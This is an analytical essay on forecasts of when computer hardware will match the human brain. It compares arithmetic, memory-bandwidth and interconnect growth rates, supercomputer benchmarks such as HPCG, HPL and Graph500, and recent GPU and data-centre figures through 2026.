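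Ten years later, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) was more pessimistic about hardware. He argues that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018 and have since gained mostly from one-off features, such as arithmetic on shorter numbers. He attributes this to the difficulty of moving data. A larger memory has to sit further from the arithmetic units, so fetching data from it takes longer, and smaller transistors improve calculation more than data movement. He says a manufacturer could easily put 10^19 FLOP/s on a chip, but the memory could not supply data fast enough to use it. He expected building bigger AI systems to remain worthwhile for one or two more years.

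If performance per dollar has stopped rising, the doubling formula no longer gives a date, and matching the brain depends on how much is spent. At 2020 prices, enough V100s for a peak of 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s would cost about $108 billion. If they lost the same share of their performance to data movement as Tianhe-2 did on HPCG, the cost would be about $6 trillion.

A week after his 2025 post, the computing company Together AI published a summary of the opposite view, *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025). In it, Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level GPU software, argues that programs use current chips very poorly and that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold improvement. Together AI has a commercial interest in this claim. Still, a tenfold gain would equal 3.3 doublings, or ten years at the slow rate, so some of the baseline penalty could disappear without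 any increase in bandwidth.

### A date from TEPS

Another forecast from the same year, Grace's *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (2015), also counts communication, but predicts that a computer matching the brain's TEPS will cost $100 an hour in only seven to fourteen years.

The price is based on Sequoia, then the leader on Graph500. According to AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS*, the machine cost about $250 million, or $5,704 an hour over a five-year life, and used another $394 of electricity an hour. It performed 23,751 billion TEPS, so a billion TEPS cost $0.26 an hour. Multiplying that by the brain's 0.18 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS gives $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

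AI Impacts assumes that this price falls tenfold every four years, so the wait is

4 × log10(4,700 ÷ 100) = 6.7 years to 4 × log10(170,000 ÷ 100) = 12.9 years.

This puts the date between 2022 and 2028. AI Impacts' upper figure of fourteen years appears to be a rounding error, since another passage gives thirteen.

Grace compares the result with compute-only dates for the same $100-an-hour standard. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computation gave about 2019, and Moravec's gave a date that had already passed, about 2009 by her earlier calculation. Counting communication therefore puts hardware parity three to nine years later than Kurzweil's date and 13 to 19 years later than Moravec's. She considers all these dates close together, given their uncertainty.

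The price of TEPS is uncertain, but if the true price were three times higher, the date would be only two years later. Among the five supercomputers whose prices AI Impacts found, a billion TEPS cost between $0.09 and $4.75 an hour. The most expensive was Tianhe-2, which used only 6% of its cores for the test. Adjusted for the idle cores, its price falls to $0.30. An iPad 3 cost $0.26, the same as the supercomputer Sequoia.

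The growth rate is much less certain. Graph500 began in 2010, and its top score rose more than a thousandfold in two years before flattening. Much of that rise probably came from owners testing existing machines for the first time and improving their programs. AI Impacts therefore couldn't measure a trend in TEPS and inferred one from FLOP/s, relying on the fairly steady ratio between the two in the top eight machines. Since FLOP/s per dollar had grown tenfold every four years, it assumed that TEPS per dollar would do the same.

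The inference is weak because the five machines with known prices all date from 2011 to 2013. Their similar ratios don't show that the ratio stays fixed over time, and it will change if bandwidth grows more slowly than arithmetic. The forecast uses the growth rate of arithmetic, so it leaves out the slow growth in bandwidth that produces Dettmers's date of 2078.

### Why the two dates are half a century apart

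Both forecasts count data movement, but the first gives 2022–2028 and the second, by Dettmers, gives 2078. Most of the difference comes from their growth rates. The first forecast assumes a tenfold improvement every four years, or a doubling every 1.2 years, while Dettmers assumes a doubling every three years. If his 21 doublings took 1.2 years each, his date would be 2040, which would remove 38 of the 50 to 56 years between the forecasts.

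The reverse substitution gives a similar result. The prices of $4,700 and $170,000 an hour are 5.6 and 10.7 doublings from $100. At three years per doubling, the TEPS forecast moves to between 2032 and 2047. That range seems a fairer estimate of the effect of slow bandwidth growth on Grace's date, though it still relies on the three-year figure.

The rest of the difference comes from what each forecaster measures in the brain. AI Impacts counts signals passed between neurons. Dettmers counts calculations inside neurons, then compares them with a benchmark score limited by slow memory. He never estimates how much data the brain moves. The difference is clearest for Tianhe-2, which appears in both sets of figures. It scored 2.1 × 10^12 TEPS on Graph500 with most of its cores idle, and AI Impacts' estimated range for the brain is 9 to 310 times that. Dettmers calculates that the machine fell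 short of the brain by a factor of 1.85 million.

The forecasts also have different targets, which hides part of the disagreement. His is for the fastest supercomputer at any price, while hers is for a machine that costs $100 an hour. Her date for the fastest supercomputer would be even earlier. Sequoia had already reached the low end of the brain's range, and at her growth rate the fastest supercomputer would pass the high end by about 2021.

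### The last resource to arrive sets the date

A machine needs enough arithmetic, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth at the same time. The date when it matches a brain is therefore the latest of the dates for each resource:

years = the largest value of doubling time × log2(threshold / baseline) across all the resources.

Each resource has its own threshold, baseline and doubling time. If arithmetic is 1,000 times short and doubles every two years, while bandwidth is 100 times short and doubles every three, both gaps take about 20 years to close. If both gaps were ten times wider, the bandwidth gap would close about three years after the arithmetic gap.

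The waits for enough computation and enough bandwidth overlap, so they shouldn't be added together, and neither should most of the costs. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) explains that FLOP/s and TEPS are capabilities of the same hardware, so a buyer who pays for one also gets some of the other. It prices the brain's arithmetic in 2015 at between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour, because its thresholds run from 10^13.5 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Storing 10 to 100 terabytes cost less than ten cents an hour, but only on slow media such as disks, which couldn't supply data fast enough for a real-time brain simulation.

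Whether arithmetic or bandwidth is last to meet the $100-an-hour standard depends on how much arithmetic the brain requires. At the prices AI Impacts gives, Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s cost about $70 an hour in 2015, which already met the standard. The date would therefore depend on when TEPS met it, between 2022 and 2028. Dettmers's threshold cost about $75 million an hour. With prices falling tenfold every four years, it would reach $100 in about 2039, long after TEPS. Bandwidth would then have no effect on the date unless its price fell much more slowly than AI Impacts assumed.

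Judging by the ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS in leading supercomputers, a machine with the brain's TEPS would also have about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This range is a rough dividing line. If the brain's computation is equivalent to fewer FLOP/s than that, communication will probably be the last resource that hardware matches, and if it is equivalent to more, arithmetic probably will be. AI Impacts expects custom chips to speed up arithmetic more than communication, which could shift the line upwards, but it had not investigated the question.

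This rule reveals a problem with the 2078 date. In Dettmers's formula, each of a neuron's 50,000 inputs takes part in 1,250 operations at every time step. A program like that does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches, and in that respect is much more like HPL than HPCG.

By the V100 figures given earlier, the program would need far more hardware for arithmetic than for memory bandwidth or capacity, so memory would not delay it. His threshold needs about 10.8 million V100s for arithmetic. If the program fetched all 50,000 inputs of every neuron at each of 200 steps a second, at one byte per input, it would need 8.6 × 10^17 bytes per second, or the bandwidth of 860,000 V100s. Storing one byte for each of his 10,000 synapses per neuron would take only about 29,000 V100s.

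Traffic between chips is harder to rule out as a bottleneck. If every neuron sent a five-byte message to each of its 10,000 targets at every step, and every target were on a different chip, each of the 10.8 million V100s would have to handle about 80 gigabytes per second. That is roughly a quarter of what a V100 can exchange with other chips, so the bandwidth would be sufficient in theory. But neither HPCG nor the three-year growth rate shows whether millions of chips could finish each exchange within five milliseconds.

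If Byrnes is right that synapses and branches should be added, not multiplied, the program does only about one operation on each number per step, so it is much more like HPCG. But the threshold would then fall to about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, only 8.2 doublings above Tianhe-2's HPCG score. The date would be 2030 at 1.8 years per doubling and 2040 at three years.

Dettmers takes his threshold from a program that reuses data heavily, but his baseline from a benchmark that hardly reuses it. HPL is the better baseline if the multiplication is kept, which puts the date at about 2042, while HPCG is defensible if the multiplication is dropped, which puts the date between 2030 and 2040. To defend the 2078 date, he would need to show that a brain program both requires 10^21 FLOP/s and reuses data as little as HPCG does.

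Memory capacity may be the last resource to become affordable for a program that copies the brain synapse by synapse at 10^15 FLOP/s, and neither forecast includes a date for it. By the earlier chip counts, hardware costing no more than a human worker could already provide enough arithmetic and memory bandwidth in 2020, but enough memory capacity was about 13 times too expensive. If memory per dollar doubles every two years, it will become affordable in about 2027.

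The rule assumes a fixed program, but programmers can often trade a plentiful resource for a scarce one, as Izhikevich did when he used extra arithmetic to save memory. The latest date is therefore when hardware can run a particular program, and a program designed to use less of the scarce resource could run sooner.

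## How fast do computation and bandwidth grow?

The 2078 date depends on bandwidth doubling only every three years, a figure Dettmers based on the network hardware of 2015. Researchers have since measured many chips and found that the memory bandwidth of a single chip does double about every three years. But three years is not a good estimate of how quickly whole machines improve or memory gets cheaper.

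### Growth per chip

Gholami and colleagues compared server hardware over 20 years. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 3.0, memory bandwidth by 1.6 and interconnect bandwidth by 1.4. For a factor g every two years,

doubling time = 2 / log2(g),

which gives about 1.3, 2.9 and 4.1 years. Over the whole period, arithmetic speed rose 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold. A chip at the end could therefore do about 600 times as many operations in the time it took to fetch one byte.

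Engineers call this problem the memory wall, a name that William Wulf and Sally McKee coined in 1995. Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in a small, fast store on the chip and fetches the other 20% from main memory, so that one operation in five needs a fetch. If a fetch takes longer than five operations, the program runs at the speed of the memory, and faster arithmetic doesn't help. Wulf and McKee also pointed out that when two things grow exponentially at different rates, the gap between them grows exponentially too.

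*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures, based on the specifications of 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, released between 2007 and 2025. The table shows doubling times in years. Those in the last column are calculated from the paper's yearly growth rates.

| Quantity | Gholami and colleagues | Nvidia's fastest GPU each year | All Nvidia data-centre GPUs | All of them, per dollar |
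| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic (16-bit in the Nvidia columns) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Memory capacity | – | 2.7 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 4.1 | – | – | – |

The two studies agree closely on arithmetic and memory bandwidth. The last column shows that, surprisingly, a dollar buys little more GPU memory than it used to. Newer GPUs have much more memory, but they also cost much more, and the launch price of the fastest one doubled about every 3.4 years.

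In 2020, enough memory to store every synapse of one mind was about 13 times too expensive. The earlier estimate that it would become affordable in about 2027 assumed that memory capacity per dollar doubles every two years. If doubling takes eight years, the date is about 2050. That is probably too pessimistic, because the launch prices are not adjusted for inflation and are for whole GPUs. A buyer who mainly needs storage could choose a chip with cheaper memory.

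### Recent accelerators

Patel and Singh list the specifications of recent chips. The TPU v7 is Google's AI chip, and the other three are Nvidia's. The ratio in the last column is the number of operations a chip must do on each byte to keep its arithmetic units busy.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth (bytes per second) | FLOP per byte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 2020 | 3.12 × 10^14 | 2.0 × 10^12 | 156 |
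| H100 | 2022 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 3.35 × 10^12 | 296 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 8.0 × 10^12 | 281 |
| TPU v7 | 2025 | 2.31 × 10^15 | 7.37 × 10^12 | 313 |

From the A100 to the B200, arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold and bandwidth fourfold. Bandwidth doubled every two years in that time, faster than its long-run trend. The ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth nearly doubled between the A100 and the H100 but has hardly changed since, so for 16-bit arithmetic the memory wall has stopped getting worse, at least for now. Chip makers seem to be putting more of their effort into memory. Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 43% more bandwidth.

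Some of the latest growth comes from using more silicon. The B200 joins two large pieces of silicon, whereas the H100 has one. Per piece, the B200's 16-bit speed is only about 14% higher than the H100's.

A program that copies the brain synapse by synapse would have a ratio far below any of these. The program assumed in the earlier chip counts performs 10^15 FLOP/s and reads 10^14 bytes per second, or ten operations per byte. On a B200, it could use less than 4% of the chip's arithmetic speed, even with perfectly optimized code.

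### Gains from shorter numbers

Part of the growth in FLOP/s comes from using numbers with fewer bits. Halving the bits in each number usually doubles the operations a chip can do per second. Gholami and colleagues say that moving from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic enabled a more than tenfold increase in computing speed, which is more than the shorter numbers alone would give. Nvidia introduced special units for multiplying 16-bit matrices at about the same time. Without a tenfold gain like this, FLOP/s would have grown 6,000-fold over the 20 years they studied, doubling every 1.6 years instead of every 1.3.

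"Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of GPU progress, is based on comparing older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at as few as 4. Del Sozzo and colleagues say this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. In 64-bit arithmetic, which the HPL benchmark requires, the speed of Nvidia's fastest GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since.

Forecasters can fairly count the gains from lowering precision to 8 bits, because Carlsmith's threshold is in 8-bit operations. But the trend toward lower precision can't continue for long, since the length of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit.

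Using fewer bits per number also saves bandwidth, but this can save little more for a brain program. The chip counts already assume one byte per synapse, and if a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, packing the weights more tightly would reduce memory and traffic by a factor of 1.7 at most.

### Why machines improve faster than chips

A machine's total memory bandwidth is the bandwidth of one chip times the number of chips, so it can grow faster than either. If bandwidth per chip doubles every 2.7 years and the number of chips in the largest machine doubles every 3 years, total bandwidth doubles every 1.4 years.

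The world's stock of AI chips shows how large this effect can be. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year, doubling about every six months. Since bandwidth per chip grows only about 1.3-fold a year, most of the increase must come from companies buying more chips. These chips are spread over many data centres, so the figure doesn't measure how fast any single machine grows.

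Adding chips reduces the communication each chip handles by less than it reduces the memory each chip reads. Storing 10^14 bytes takes about 520 B200s. If each neuron's 1,160 synapses are scattered at random, as in the earlier example, every chip receives a message from about 89% of all neurons each time they fire. Doubling the number of chips halves the memory each one has to read, but the share of neurons that send it messages falls only to 67%. Total traffic between chips rises by about half, because two of a neuron's synapses that used to share a chip, and so needed only one message, are now often on different chips and need two.

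Links between chips have improved faster than the 4.1-year trend. The V100, from 2017, could exchange 300 gigabytes per second with other chips, and the B200 can exchange 1,800, a doubling every 2.7 years. But these fast links connect only chips that sit close together, such as the 72 GPUs in one of Nvidia's racks, and a larger machine needs a slower network to connect its racks.

### Physical and economic limits

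Moving data takes far more energy than calculating with it. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for reading 64 bits from memory outside the chip, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip.

Those figures describe an older generation of chips, and today's memory must use less energy per read. At 1,300 picojoules per read, a B200 would need 1,300 watts to read its memory at full speed, but the whole chip is designed for about 1,000. Dividing the chip's power by its bandwidth gives an upper limit of 125 picojoules per byte, so reading 10^14 bytes per second would take at most 12.5 kilowatts. That is far more than the 20 watts a brain uses, but it is a small load for a data centre. Energy therefore seems to slow the growth of bandwidth without preventing hardware from matching one brain.

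Chip makers have also increased performance by using more power. Nvidia's fastest GPU drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 in 2025. Bandwidth per watt doubled every 3.9 years, while 16-bit arithmetic per watt doubled every 1.6 years.

Memory that is both large and fast is expensive. The fastest kind, SRAM, is on the chip and takes up a lot of space. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside most AI chips, holds more but costs much more to make than ordinary modules, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*.

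HBM made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Venkat Somala of Epoch AI. AI chips used more than 90% of the HBM produced in 2025, and HBM prices jumped in early 2026. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage will last until at least the end of 2027.

Packaging is another constraint. GPUs are already close to the largest area that chip-printing equipment can expose at once, which is one reason Nvidia now joins two pieces of silicon. Stacking more layers would save space and shorten the distance data travels, but heat is harder to remove from a stack.

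Transistors may also stop shrinking. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and assumed that transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. It predicts that GPUs will level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. This prediction is for 32-bit arithmetic, so the 16-bit speeds in the table above don't contradict it.

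How much a plateau would matter depends on the threshold. Matching a brain's arithmetic would take one to ten such chips if the threshold is 10^15 FLOP/s, but one to ten million if it is Dettmers's 10^21.

### Have GPUs already stopped improving?

In a December 2025 post, Dettmers claims that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018, and he bases this on "the physical reality of computation". In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a podcast with Dettmers and Dan Fu of Together AI, Turck (2026) relates this to the von Neumann bottleneck, the delay and energy use caused by keeping memory and arithmetic units apart.

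For arithmetic, the data don't support a peak in 2018. Somala finds that the performance per dollar of the chips companies bought grew about 49% a year from 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year. It also calculates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the P100, a GPU from 2016, at 5.5 times the price after inflation. Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations, which seem to count an operation on a longer number as more work. If so, shorter numbers alone can't explain the gain, although special units for multiplying matrices probably explain a good part of it.

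Dettmers has a much better case on memory. Carlsmith priced a V100 at about $10,000 in 2020, and Patel and Singh put a B200 at $30,000 to $40,000. At those prices, a B200 provides about six times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar as a V100, but only about twice as much memory capacity and a little over twice the bandwidth. These are rough street prices, but the comparison is consistent with the slow growth in memory per dollar that Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

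Fu replies that programs waste most of current chips' capacity. According to Together AI, leading training runs, such as those for the language models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of the available FLOP/s, and running finished models often uses less than 10%. Fu also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers. He adds that developers trained today's models on older hardware, so the effects of the newest chips have yet to appear.

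Better code can bring a program closer to a GPU's peak speed. The first version of FlashAttention, which performs one of the main calculations in language models, reached 25–40% of peak speed, and the second reached 50–73% on an A100.

But low use of the arithmetic units isn't always waste. The brain program above leaves most of a B200's arithmetic capacity unused because it already uses all of the chip's bandwidth. Better code would speed it up only by reading fewer bytes.

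A large language model can produce more than one token per read of its weights by using speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. A brain program would need something similar, such as a way to predict its neurons' activity over the next few steps with little computation, but nobody has shown that this would work.

Fu and Dettmers could both be right, because Fu's argument is mainly about the baseline and Dettmers's is about the growth rate. Going from 20% to full use of a chip would be a one-time fivefold gain, or 2.3 doublings. Dettmers's point about moving data seems more important for running a single mind, since much of the arithmetic capacity that Fu wants to recover would still be unusable.

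### Are flat chips the wrong hardware?

*The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that communication, memory bandwidth and energy make ordinary chips badly suited to emulating a brain, however much the chips improve.

The first is geometric. If you cut a three-dimensional network of N units in half, the cut is a surface with room for about N^(2/3) connections. On a flat chip, the cut is a line with room for about N^(1/2). The brain therefore has an advantage of N^(1/6). The preprint puts this at 660 for 86 billion neurons, but the sixth root of 86 billion is about 66. The argument also treats the whole computer as one huge flat chip, but a real machine has many chips, connected by cables that run in three dimensions.

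The bandwidth argument is better, but it doesn't show that bandwidth is the main obstacle. The preprint's estimate is that an emulation needs 4.8 × 10^15 bytes per second, based on 7,000 synapses per neuron, one spike per second and eight bytes per update. About 1,400 H100s have that much bandwidth. But the preprint's estimate for the synaptic weights is 400 terabytes, which would fill 5,000 H100s. That many H100s would have more than three times the bandwidth needed.

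That margin disappears if the program reads and writes small pieces of data scattered across memory, which can reduce a GPU's bandwidth to 1–10% of its peak, according to the preprint. The emulation would then need 14,000 to 140,000 H100s. The preprint calls a machine of 10,000 to a million GPUs impractical, but Amazon has already built a cluster of about 500,000 AI chips.

The preprint makes a larger mistake in its energy argument. It assumes that an H100 performs about 10^13 operations per second, about a hundredth of its actual 16-bit speed, and so gets 60 picojoules per operation instead of about 0.7. At 0.7 picojoules each, 10^14 operations per second would take about 70 watts, not 6 kilowatts. At the preprint's figure of 640 picojoules per 64-bit read, reading memory once per operation would take 64 kilowatts. So the preprint is right that moving data takes much more energy than arithmetic,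 but its headline estimate of 6 megawatts doesn't follow from its numbers.

As a remedy, it proposes combining two technologies. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by storing synaptic weights next to the circuits that use them and by working only when a spike arrives. Photonic links send data as light, and one link can carry a hundred signals at different wavelengths. Together they could make moving data much more efficient, but nobody has built the combined design. It is meant to run a billion neurons on up to 500 watts. At the same power per neuron, a whole brain would need up to 43 kilowatts, not much less than the preprint's lowest estimate for GPUs, 60 kilowatts. Photonic systems still depend on electronic memory. Patel and Singh conclude that neither technology is ready for production at the scale of the largest AI systems.

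They consider processing-in-memory the most promising near-term approach. It puts simple arithmetic units inside or next to the memory, so less data has to leave it. This is close to the kind of chip that Cannell thinks a brain program needs.

Some companies already sell chips that keep all their data in SRAM. Cerebras makes one the size of a silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 2.1 × 10^16 bytes per second. If a mind fits into 10 gigabytes, as Byrnes thinks possible, one wafer could easily hold and run it. A program that stores 10^14 synapses would need about 2,300 wafers and would leave nearly all of their bandwidth unused.

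For that program, cheaper and slower memory would be more useful. Qualcomm's AI200 card, from 2026, has 768 gigabytes of the type of memory used in phones, almost ten times as much as an H100. About 130 cards could store 10^14 bytes. Each would have to read its whole memory about once a second, or about 768 gigabytes per second, less than a quarter of an H100's bandwidth. Qualcomm plans a successor for 2027 that moves computation closer to the memory, and claims it will have more than ten times the effective bandwidth.

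## How do the forecasts stand against the machines of 2026?

Dettmers's dates are still decades away, but his growth rates can be compared with benchmark results since 2015. The HPCG record has doubled about every 2.3 years, which is slower than the 1.8 years he assumed for his date of 2053 but faster than the three years he assumed for 2078.

### Dettmers's three rates

His baseline, Tianhe-2's 0.58 petaflop/s, was the HPCG record when the machine set it in 2014. LineShine took the record in June 2026 with 22.00 petaflop/s and still held it in November, according to TOP500 (2026). The record therefore rose 38-fold in 12 years:

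12 ÷ log2(22.00 ÷ 0.58) = 12 ÷ 5.2 = 2.3 years per doubling.

The table compares this with his rates. The third column shows what the record would have been at each rate by November 2026, about eleven and a half years after his forecast. The last column restarts the projection from LineShine's score and keeps his threshold.

| Years per doubling | Dettmers's date | HPCG record by November 2026 (petaflop/s) | Date counted from LineShine |
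| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05 | 2037 | 1,150 | 2042 |
| 1.8 | 2053 | 49 | 2054 |
| 3 | 2078 | 8 | 2073 |
| 2.3 (observed) | – | 22 (actual) | 2062 |

The fastest rate was wrong by a factor of about 50. The other two missed by factors of two to three, in opposite directions.

The rerun date of 2062 is arithmetic, and it assumes that growth continues at its past average. The remaining gap is

log2(1.075 × 10^21 ÷ (2.2 × 10^16)) = 15.6 doublings,

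which take 36 years at 2.3 years each.

The same calculation with HPL scores gives about 2046. Tianhe-2 scored 33.86 petaflop/s in 2013, and LineShine's 2,198 is 65 times higher. That is 6.0 doublings in 13 years, or one every 2.2 years. At that rate, the 8.9 doublings still needed to reach the threshold would take about 20 years.

Both dates depend slightly on the starting year. Counting from 2015, when Dettmers wrote, gives 2042 for HPL and 2059 for HPCG. HPL performance has doubled every 1.8 years since then, exactly his middle rate. The combined HPL score of all 500 systems, which depends less on any single machine, supports a doubling time of about two years. It rose from 361 petaflop/s in mid-2015 to the 19,570 that Tom's Hardware gives for November 2026.

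Counting bandwidth delays the date by 16 years in the rerun, from 2046 to 2062, compared with 36 years in the original calculation, from 2042 to 2078. The delay is shorter mostly because the HPCG record has doubled almost as often as the HPL record, whereas Dettmers expected bandwidth to improve much more slowly than arithmetic. Nearly all of the remaining 16 years comes from LineShine's starting score on HPCG, which is a hundredth of its HPL score.

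### A jump and a plateau

The record doubled every 2.3 years on average, but its growth was very uneven. In 2017 the K computer's 0.603 petaflop/s was still barely above Tianhe-2's score. Fugaku then raised the record to 16.00 petaflop/s, according to Fujitsu's *Supercomputer Fugaku retains first place worldwide in HPCG and Graph500 rankings* (2022). That was a 27-fold rise in five years or less. From 2022 to 2026 the record grew by 38%. At that pace it would double about every nine years.

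Fugaku's designers gave it unusually high bandwidth for its arithmetic speed, and the machines that later topped the list mostly improved on its arithmetic speed. The American machine Frontier has three times Fugaku's HPL score but a lower HPCG score, 14.05 petaflop/s.

Some of the later growth also came from using more power. Dividing HPCG scores by the power figures in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives 0.54 petaflop/s per megawatt for Fugaku, 0.59 for El Capitan and 0.52 for LineShine. These ratios are approximate, since a machine may draw less power on HPCG than on HPL, but the largest machines seem to get hardly more HPCG performance per megawatt than Fugaku did. This supports Dettmers's view that bandwidth would be hard to improve, even though his three-year rate has so far been too slow.

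A second complication is that the HPCG date may be too late, because HPCG uses 64-bit numbers, while the brain programs described earlier store a synapse in 8 bits. A machine limited by memory bandwidth could fetch up to eight times as many of these per second. An eightfold gain is three doublings, or about seven years, which would move the date from 2062 to as early as 2055.

The choice of threshold matters more than any of this. Byrnes's correction to Dettmers's formula lowers the threshold to about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. LineShine's HPL score is already 12 times that, and its HPCG score is three doublings short, which puts the HPCG date at about 2033. Even the HPCG score is 22 times Carlsmith's threshold of 10^15 FLOP/s.

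### The brain's TEPS on 8,192 GPUs

AI Impacts estimated that the brain performs between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). NVIDIA reports that a cluster of 8,192 H100s in Dallas came first on the November 2025 Graph500 list with 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS, which is 23 times the bottom of that range and 64% of the top.

The fastest machine on the list matches a brain on most of AI Impacts' range, but progress was slower than the forecast implied. At AI Impacts' growth rate, the record would have passed the top of the range by about 2021. Instead, it rose 17-fold in the eleven years after Sequoia's score of November 2014, doubling every 2.7 years, which is close to Dettmers's figure for interconnect bandwidth.

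Much of the recent growth came from better programs. An earlier Graph500 list includes two other H100 machines, and the score per chip rose more than fourfold between the slowest of the three runs and the Dallas record:

| Machine | H100s | TEPS | TEPS per H100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EOS | 3,328 | 3.9 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^10 |
| Dallas, earlier run | 4,096 | 1.27 × 10^14 | 3.1 × 10^10 |
| Dallas, November 2025 | 8,192 | 4.1 × 10^14 | 5.0 × 10^10 |

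The GPU counts for the first two rows assume eight chips per computer. NVIDIA attributes its result to active messaging, in which the program leaves each part of the network where it is stored and sends small messages to be processed there. It groups the messages to use the connections efficiently. Programmers had already used this technique on ordinary processors, where hundreds of threads can send messages at once. NVIDIA moved all of the messaging onto GPUs, which can have hundreds of thousands of threads doing so. NVIDIA sells these chips, so its comparisons with rival machines deserve some caution. Grouping messages in this way could also reduce the overhead in brain simulations.

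The test network, with 35 trillion links, was no larger than the largest one of 2014 and still much smaller than a brain. Fugaku has searched a network four times as large, with about 1.4 × 10^14 links, or nearly 80% of the low estimate of the brain's synapse count. It did so at 2.04 × 10^14 TEPS, which is also within the brain's estimated range. However, following links is much simpler than simulating neurons.

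### What brain-level TEPS costs

AI Impacts forecast that matching the brain's TEPS would cost $100 an hour by 2022 if the low estimate of the brain's TEPS is right, and by 2028 if the high estimate is. NVIDIA claims that its run delivered three times the performance per dollar of a comparable entry, but it gives no price. We can still roughly estimate the hourly cost with AI Impacts' method, which spreads the purchase price over five years.

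At 50 billion TEPS per chip, matching the brain takes between 360 and 12,800 H100s. Patel and Singh put the newer B200 at $30,000 to $40,000. If an H100 costs $30,000, that comes to about $0.68 an hour over five years, so the brain's TEPS cost

360 × $0.68 = about $250 an hour, to 12,800 × $0.68 = about $8,800 an hour.

By this estimate, the low-end forecast for 2022 has not yet come true, though it is only a factor of 2.5 away. For the high-end forecast to come true, the price would have to fall almost 90-fold by 2028, which is very unlikely.

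The real cost is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out networking, buildings and electricity, which rental prices cover. If an H100 rented for $1 an hour, the low figure would be $360 an hour and the high one $12,800. The low end would meet the $100 standard only if an H100 rented for 28 cents an hour.

Newer chips might do better. The B200 has 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth. If its TEPS scaled by the same factor and it cost $30,000, the low-end price would fall to about $100. But a Graph500 score also depends on the connections between chips, so the $100 figure is a guess.

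AI Impacts overestimated how fast the price of TEPS would fall. A billion TEPS cost $0.26 an hour on Sequoia and about 1.4 cents on the H100s roughly eleven years later, a 19-fold fall. The forecast rate, tenfold every four years, would have cut the price more than 500-fold. The price has instead halved about every 2.6 years. At that pace, the brain's TEPS will cost $100 an hour between about 2029 and 2043.

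The rate was wrong because the ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS did not stay near 500 or 600. In the latest available scores, Fugaku has about 2,200 FLOP/s of HPL performance for each TEPS and Frontier has about 46,000. Each machine's Graph500 run used about 96% as many cores as its HPL run, so idle hardware doesn't explain the change. Frontier's Graph500 code may be less efficient, but even Fugaku's ratio is about four times the old one.

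At these ratios, a machine with the brain's TEPS would have roughly 4 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, compared with 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 on AI Impacts' figures. If a brain's computation takes 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP/s, as seems most reasonable, communication is now more clearly the scarcer resource, and so likely to be the last to reach the brain's level.

### Has an AI data centre already passed 10^21?

The largest AI data centres can do far more low-precision arithmetic than any machine on the TOP500. Epoch AI measures their size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. According to ITPro, Epoch's November 2026 analysis put the two biggest sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, at 2,120,369 H100-equivalents. If that is their combined total, the larger site has at least 1.06 million.

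An H100 performs up to 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits and about twice that at 8 bits. The larger site's peak is therefore at least

1.06 million × 1.98 × 10^15 = 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 8 bits.

This is twice Dettmers's threshold. At 16 bits, the site falls about 2% short of it. A forecaster who considers only compute could reasonably say that hardware has already matched one brain, if they accept 10^21 FLOP/s as equal to a brain and, like Carlsmith, think 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough.

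The result depends heavily on the choice of precision. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) reports that Lux, a new American machine with more than 4,000 GPUs, can do 317 petaflop/s at 64 bits, 20,000 at 8 bits and 40,000 at 4 bits. Going from 64 bits to 8 raises its speed 63-fold. That is six doublings, which would take 13 years at the pace of the HPL record.

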